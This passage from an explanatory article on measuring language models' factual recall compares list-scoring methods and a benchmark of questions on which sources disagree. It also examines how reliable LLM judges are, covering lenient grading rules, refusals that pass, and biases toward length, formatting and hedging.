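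The gain slightly overstates what the models did not know. Annotators wrote each gold list from a single table, and a true item that the table omits counts as wrong. Only a model given the page can see which items the annotator had. The experiment also does not distinguish facts that a model never learned from facts that it stored but could not produce, a failure that Calderon and colleagues found to be common. Still, neither problem is likely to account for most of a 50-point gain.

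### Lists with details

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.0% on simple lists in the closed-book test and about half that, 22.4%, on complex ones. But its precision and recall, which Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also report from simple text matching, were higher on the complex questions. The table gives the scores for Claude without extended reasoning and for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at its minimal reasoning setting.

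| Model | Questions | Judged F1 (%) | Text-matched precision (%) | Text-matched recall (%) | Format score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Simple | 43.0 | 41.9 | 38.9 | 73.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Complex | 22.4 | 50.9 | 42.1 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Simple | 48.4 | 28.5 | 44.1 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Complex | 27.9 | 52.1 | 45.7 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | All | 40.1 | 38.1 | 44.8 | 39.9 |

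Text matching checks separately whether the name and each detail appear anywhere in the gold answer. The judge gives one verdict per item, so a single wrong detail loses the credit for the whole item.

A model asked which stunt awards *John Wick: Chapter 4* was nominated for, with the recipient and result for each, might invent an award, name the film as the recipient and say that it won. Text matching would give this item a precision of 2/3, because the film's title and the word "Won" both appear in the gold answer, next to other awards, and only the invented award's name has no match. The judge should mark the item wrong.

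Asking for more details also makes a mistake more likely. Another question asks for the large stadiums that opened in California between 2017 and 2024, each with its opening year, city, capacity, type and home team. If a model had a 90% chance of getting the name and each of the five details right, and the chances were independent, it would get all six right for a stadium only 53% of the time. Its text-matching score would still be about 90%.

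The judge's grading may be too strict for a reader who will check the figures anyway. But text matching is a poor substitute on complex questions, because it can give credit for a detail attached to the wrong name.

Every model had lower judged F1 on complex questions. Most models, including Claude, had higher text-matched precision on them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best performer overall, did not. The claim that models find lists with details harder is therefore supported only if it refers to getting whole items right.

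### A reversal in the average

Across all questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's text-matched recall was higher than its precision (44.8% vs. 38.1%), so the model appears to say slightly too much. The gap was much wider on simple lists (44.1% vs. 28.5%), but on complex lists precision was higher than recall (52.1% vs. 45.7%). Averaging hid this reversal, much as it did for the invented models A and B, but here the question types also differed in how many units each item contained.

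The format score, which measures the share of items with the right structure, suggests a cause. Simple questions require only names, so Gemini's score of 3.8% on simple lists, against 92.7% on complex ones, indicates that it nearly always added unrequested details. Text matching counts each of those details as a separate item, and most would not appear in a gold list that contains only names.

A reply from a different model, Qwen 3.5 35B, shows the effect. When asked which Academy Awards *All Quiet on the Western Front* won, the model listed all four and wrongly added Best Visual Effects, so its precision over awards was 80%. It also included categories, a country and the names of two winners. The text-matching rule splits the reply into 13 parts and matches only eight, which lowers precision to 62%. Three of the five unmatched parts, Germany, James Friend and Volker Bertelmann, are correct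 for the awards they are listed with.

Gemini's judged F1 supports the same explanation. With a precision of 28.5%, F1 could not exceed 44.4% even with perfect recall, but Gemini's judged F1 on simple lists was 48.4%. The judge must therefore have accepted more than 28.5% of whole items. Some of the difference could come from names that the judge recognised and text matching missed, but Claude, which usually kept to the requested format, had a much smaller difference between its judged and text-matched scores.

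So Gemini's low precision on simple lists is weak evidence that it named many wrong items. But extra details may not fully explain the reversal. Gemini 3 Flash had a smaller one, with recall ahead by 4.5 points on simple lists and precision ahead by 1.9 on complex ones, even though its format score on simple lists was 87.3%. To learn whether a model's recall exceeds its precision on lists, an evaluator would do better to publish the judge's precision and recall separately for each type of question than to combine them into F1, as Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran do in their main results.

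### Questions on which sources disagree

Most factual tests assume that a question has a settled answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 closed-book questions on which published sources disagree. One asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as August 26, 1910 and others as August 27. The researchers found the disagreements in web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. They kept a question only if human reviewers approved it and a web search found independent support for each account.

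Models were instructed to state all the values they recalled if reputable sources differed, and to give one if they knew only one. A judge model then graded each reply as complete if it covered every account, partial if it covered only some, and failed if it covered none or endorsed a wrong one. The table shows four of the 32 models. Its last two columns assume two accounts per question and count failed replies as zero.

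| Model | Complete (%) | Partial (%) | Failed (%) | Pass rate if either account is enough (%) | Recall over accounts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 52.4 | 45.3 | 2.4 | 97.6 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2 | 50.5 | 5.4 | 94.6 | 69.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.0 | 64.1 | 3.9 | 96.1 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 46.3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 35.4 |

Kimi-K3 did best, but it gave only one account on 45.3% of questions. These are precision-heavy failures. A test that accepted either account would pass nearly 98% of Kimi-K3's replies without detecting any of these failures. It would also rank DeepSeek-V4-Pro above Claude Opus 4.8, although Claude gave both accounts much more often.

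The gap of about two points between Kimi-K3 and its nearest rivals means little, because the 1,094 questions come from only 402 disagreements. Regardless of such small differences, all three of the best models gave partial replies to 45% to 48% of questions and failed on fewer than 3%.

Models omitted answers much more often for some kinds of disagreement than for others. Across the 32 models, an average of 38.9% of replies were complete when sources had measured or estimated something differently, compared with about 18% when reports conflicted or described different moments in an event. Thirty models gave both of the usual estimates for deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic, 50 million and 100 million, but none gave both reported years for Mary Leakey's discovery of the Laetoli footprints. Models may recall the two death tolls together because estimates lend themselves to ranges and writers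 often quote these two together.

Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a public web collection supported each account, then estimated how the results changed with coverage of one account when coverage of the other stayed the same. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage of the less common account was associated with 15.1 more complete replies and 15.4 fewer partial ones per 100. The same increase for the more common account was associated with 14.2 more partial replies and 10.2 fewer failures per 100. This suggests that the less common account must appear often in a model's training data before the model will include it in a reply, though the researchers could not check any model's training data.

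Reasoning helped some models recall the second account. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete replies by 14 points, but slightly lowered the share for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. Qwen3.5-4B gave both reported dates for Marilyn Monroe's death without reasoning, but with reasoning it gave only one and added that no reputable source reported another. That is worse than just omitting the other date, because it discourages the reader from checking.

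However, a reply that leaves out an account is not always less useful. None of the models gave both figures, 78 and 80, for the votes in favour of New Zealand's marriage bill at its first reading. Pan and colleagues describe this as a corrected tally, so a reader who wants the result needs only the corrected number. Models that gave both dates for Mother Teresa typically explained that she was born on August 26 and baptised on August 27. That reply is more useful than either date alone, mainly because it explains the discrepancy, but a reply that only listed both dates would score the same on recall over accounts.

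The scoring may also be generous on precision. The judge is instructed not to penalise additional values that a model presents as variants from other sources, so a model could add a doubtful third date without being penalised. SimpleQA is much stricter about hedges. If its gold answer were August 26 alone, a reply that gave that date and added "but it may have been August 27" would risk being graded incorrect, even though the other test could count the same reply as complete.

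## How reliable the graders are

Evaluators use judge models mainly because they can recognise that "six" and "6" are the same answer, which string matching can't do unless someone has listed both. But how a judge treats everything else in a reply depends on its instructions.

### What the prompts ask for

Many judges read the whole reply and return a single verdict. The grading prompt in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tells GPT-4o to mark a reply correct if "ANY part" of it agrees with the right answer. The prompt also supplies a known wrong answer and tells GPT-4o to mark a reply incorrect if it explicitly agrees with that answer.

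*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) has the judge fill in a form instead. The judge first records whether the reply commits to one answer, offers several without choosing, or gives none. It then compares the chosen answer with the gold answers and notes any false statement about what was asked. A program converts the entries into a score from 0 to 1.

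An item-by-item judge, like the one in ListQA, gives a verdict on each candidate. The table applies these rules and containment to four replies to a question whose gold answer is Sweden. (The form's final score also includes the judge's own estimate, with a weight of 10%, which the table leaves out.)

| Reply | Whole-reply judge, "any part" rule | Form | Item-by-item judge | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
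| Sweden | Correct | 1 | Precision 1/1, recall 1/1 | 1 |
| The country is Sweden, whose capital is Stockholm | Correct | 1 | Precision 1/1, recall 1/1 | 1 |
| Sweden, Norway or Denmark | Correct, or unclear if the supplied wrong answer is Norway or Denmark | 0.25 | Precision 1/3, recall 1/1 | 1 |
| I don't know | Incorrect | 0 | No items, recall 0/1 | 0 |

A list of guesses can pass under the "any part" rule, as it can under containment. The instruction is at fault, because the same list would fail under SimpleQA's original rules.

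Suppose the second reply had named Oslo as Sweden's capital. The "any part" rule would still pass it, and so would the form, under which the judge ignores errors in details the question did not ask about. A judge that splits replies into claims would reject the claim about Oslo, but with only the gold answer "Sweden" to check against, it would find no support for Stockholm either. To tell the two replies apart, a judge needs outside evidence or its own knowledge. Under one rubric in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), the judge uses its own knowledge to rate truthfulness from 1 to 5 without a gold answer, and gives a 3 to a reply that mixes correct and incorrect claims.

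### Errors on short answers

The prompts call for these grades, but judges do not always give them. Feng and colleagues tested several graders on answers that five older systems gave to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Some of these systems could search for documents. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers and settled on a right-or-wrong verdict for 384. The three graders with "judge" in their names in the table below all ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and saw only the question, the gold answers and the reply.

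| Grader | Average credit given to wrong answers (%) | Average credit withheld from right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0 | 82.1 |
| Token F1 | 6.9 | 66.6 |
| Containment | 5.8 | 28.4 |
| Judge, right or wrong | 2.7 | 19.8 |
| Judge, score from 0 to 1 | 6.2 | 16.9 |
| Judge, five levels | 7.1 | 16.1 |
| Form, with facts from Wikipedia | 7.3 | 8.2 |

The judges did better than containment mainly by recognising more right answers. They did not consistently give wrong answers less credit, and the five-level judge gave them slightly more than containment did. The strictest judge still rejected about one right answer in five.

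Incomplete gold answers cause many of these rejections. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers originally labeled incorrect in the dataset were factually right. A judge that sees only the gold answers has little basis for accepting a correct answer that isn't among them.

The form-based grader therefore uses a short note of facts from Wikipedia when a reply does not match a gold answer. The model that writes the note is not given the reply, so a persuasive wrong answer cannot influence the choice of evidence. The researchers were testing their own method, but they fixed the rules of the comparison before labelling the answers. The form-based grader's advantage did not extend to answers that the original labels marked correct, where the right-or-wrong judge made fewer errors. When GPT-6.1 Terra did the grading, the form-based grader's average error was no lower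 than the other judges'.

### Counting false details

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested how sensitive graders are to false details in *Can We Trust the Judges?*. They took 100 paragraph-length gold answers from Natural Questions and had a language model write five versions of each. The first was a faithful paraphrase, and each later version contained more false details than the one before.

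Six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters scored each version as a whole against the gold answer. The rank correlation between their scores and the amount of damage ranged from −0.70 to −0.86, where −1 would mean that every added round of errors lowered the score. Methods that split the answer into claims and checked each one reached −0.94 to −0.96. Model size does not explain the gap, because Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.86 as a whole-answer judge, while a method that used it only to split answers into claims, and a small specialised model to check them, reached −0.94.

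Part of this advantage is built into the test, because the researchers measured damage by how many facts they had changed, and the claim-based methods also count facts. The whole-answer judges may also have been right to ignore some changes. In one example, the question is who the United States won its independence from. The first three damaged versions get dates and other details wrong but still name the British, and only the last one says "Spanish rule". A judge that passed the first three would be right about the question asked, though a reader would get a false date for the Declaration of Independence. So the study is better evidence for using claim-by-claim grading to measure false additions than for using it to decide whether a reply answers the question.

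### Putting a whole list in one prompt

Checking items one at a time takes many calls to the judge. Fewer calls are needed if one prompt lists all the gold facts and all the model's facts and asks which match. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) found that the judge then often matches a gold fact to itself, since the gold list is in the prompt, and marks it as covered by the reply. The judge also links facts that share only a name or a topic.

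Self-matching especially hides failures where the model's answer is correct but incomplete. If a model answers the Benelux question with only "Luxembourg" and the judge counts Belgium and the Netherlands as present because they appear in its own copy of the gold list, measured recall rises from 1/3 to 3/3.

LongRecall keeps the lists apart by working in stages:

1. It splits the gold answer and the reply into facts that make sense on their own.
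2. For each gold fact, it picks out the few facts in the reply with the most similar wording.
3. A judge model decides whether any of those candidates, alone or together, establish the gold fact.
4. If none do, the program looks for candidates with a similar meaning and asks the judge again.

The researchers tested this on GPT-4o's answers to questions from QAMPARI, which averages 13 gold answers per question, and RoMQA, which averages 108. The F1 in the table measures how well each method identified the gold facts that a reply covered, not how good the replies were. The hard cases are those where the methods disagreed.

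| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | QAMPARI, hard cases | RoMQA, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for the exact name | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| One prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| LongRecall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| LongRecall, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

On the ordinary cases, the single prompt did worse than a plain search for the name. The prompt found most of the facts that the replies covered, but 64% of its reported matches on QAMPARI and 77% on RoMQA were wrong. Staging removed most of these errors with the same judge model, so the model's ability was not the main problem.

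The reference verdicts came from another judge, Llama 3.3 70B, which judged one pair of facts at a time. On 80 pairs from QAMPARI, its kappa with the majority of human annotators was 0.87. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. LongRecall also checks a few facts at a time, so it may share some errors with Llama, but that could hardly explain gaps of more than 30 points.

The choice of judge still matters with staged grading. In a check of 50 hard cases from each of the two tests, Gemini wrongly accepted a match in 28% of cases on both tests, while Qwen did so in 6% on one and 10% on the other. LongRecall measures only recall, so an evaluator would need to check precision separately.

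### Refusals that pass

In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) study systems that store past conversations and retrieve parts of them to help a model answer questions. They stopped reporting judge scores after finding that their judging protocol often marked a reply correct when the model had declined to answer.

The paper gives the same range, 11% to 65% depending on the system, for two different quantities. In one passage, it is the share of abstentions that the protocol scored as correct. In two others, it is the share of replies judged correct that were abstentions. For example, if a system declines 40 questions, the judge passes 20 of those abstentions, and the system also answers 30 questions correctly, then 50% of its abstentions passed, but abstentions make up 40% of the replies judged correct. On either reading, the protocol rewarded systems that retrieved nothing and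 declined to answer. Correcting for this reversed the ranking of methods on LongMemEval, one of the paper's main tests.

Containment would fail nearly all of these refusals, and SimpleQA's "not attempted" grade at least gives a judge somewhere to put them.

Behnam and Wang also object that the judge's verdicts changed from run to run. They rescored the same 50 outputs 20 times at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimise randomness, and got accuracies from 0.30 to 0.38. The provider reported seven backend configurations over 2,000 scoring calls, which may explain some of the variation.

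The range amounts to four answers out of 50. The random choice of questions adds more uncertainty, since an accuracy of about 0.34 on 50 questions has a standard error of nearly 7 points. Averaging several runs would reduce the judge's variation, but it wouldn't correct a rule that passes refusals. The right-or-wrong judge in the tests by Feng and colleagues was more stable, changing its verdict on about 2% of answers between two runs. The treatment of refusals is therefore the more serious of the two objections, although these systems answer with retrieved text, and the rates for closed-book models could differ.

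### Length and expressed doubt

People often suspect that judges prefer longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was padded to about 2.8 times the length of the other, so a fair judge would call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
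|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

In 50 pairs of answers, Llama chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one. Claude chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could be chance. Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the judges strongly preferred Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content. Their bias scores ranged from +0.40 to +0.76.

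These judges compared two general answers without a gold answer. A judge that only checks whether a reply says "Sweden" has less opportunity to reward padding, so the bias is probably smaller in factual grading.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how expressed doubt affects the grading of factual answers when judges are given the gold answers. It took 2,000 answers that people had already graded and added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" without changing the facts. The table gives the share of GPT-4's 844 correct answers that each of four judges accepted.

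| Judge | No phrase (%) | Confident phrase (%) | Doubtful phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

Confident phrases did not make any of these judges more likely to accept a right answer, but doubtful phrases lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 19 points. Doubtful wording barely affected human graders, whose accuracy on a sample of 100 answers was 87.3% with no added phrase and 87.0% with a doubtful one. Some of the added phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", sound like refusals, so a judge might reasonably hesitate over them.

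These judges are old, and the rates for current ones may be much lower. Evaluators can also use the prompt to tell the judge not to penalise a correct answer for being cautious, brief or hedged, as the rubric in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* does. In the 2024 tests, changes to the prompt reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### What high agreement can hide

Judges can agree closely with people when each decision is small. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues checked their judge's verdicts on 500 single facts and found that 92% were right for short answers and 94% for long ones. For *EnronQA* (2025), a set of questions about emails, one of the researchers relabelled 200 verdicts and disagreed with four, though that judge had an easier task because it could read the relevant email. In ListQA, which was graded item by item, judge and human scores had a correlation of 0.965. BeQu's judge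 rejected nearly all facts with a deliberate error.

A judge can agree with human raters on most answers and still make most of its errors in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, reports 88.3% agreement between a judge and human raters. Of all the answers, 10.8% were accepted by the raters but rejected by the judge, and only 0.9% were the reverse. The judge therefore gave GPT-4o an accuracy of 62.1%, while the raters gave it 72.0%. The paper's example of a wrongly rejected answer is accurate but underspecified, so a model that favors precision over recall would probably lose more marks than others.

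Measures of agreement can also leave out the difficult replies. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.936 between its judge and human annotators, calculated after dropping the replies on which the two annotators disagreed. The dropped replies probably include ambiguous ones that a judge would also struggle to grade.

Agreement with human raters can't reveal a bad grading rule if the raters follow the same rule. With the "any part" prompt, the judge agreed with one rater on 90.2% of 235 replies and with another on 86.0%, but both raters used the judge's criteria. If the judge and both raters passed a list of guesses, that would count as agreement.

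A judge can have high overall accuracy and still grade hedged answers poorly, because most answers aren't hedged. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, or about 17% of all answers. At that rate, a judge that graded 97% of the unhedged answers correctly but only 60% of the hedged ones would still be about 91% accurate overall.

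Such errors can distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the first hedges 5 of those correct answers while the second hedges 40. A judge that rejects a fifth of the hedged correct answers and makes no other mistakes would grade 95.5% of the 200 replies correctly, but it would score the first model at 69% and the second at 62%.

Replies that list several candidate answers cause the opposite error. If they make up 2% of the replies that researchers check by hand, a judge that wrongly passes all of them loses only 2 percentage points of agreement with the researchers. The same judge would badly overstate the score of a model that lists three names for every question. Reporting agreement separately for hedged, multi-candidate and declined replies would expose both problems, if the sample includes enough of each.

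Feng and colleagues found some direct evidence that it matters which answers a judge misgrades. They used judge scores to choose between four ways of estimating how likely a model's answers were to be right. On one group of 20 answers, a five-level judge led to the wrong choice in every run. They then shuffled the judge's scores among answers with the same human verdict, which kept the number and size of its errors the same. Only 8.2% of the shuffles led to the wrong choice.
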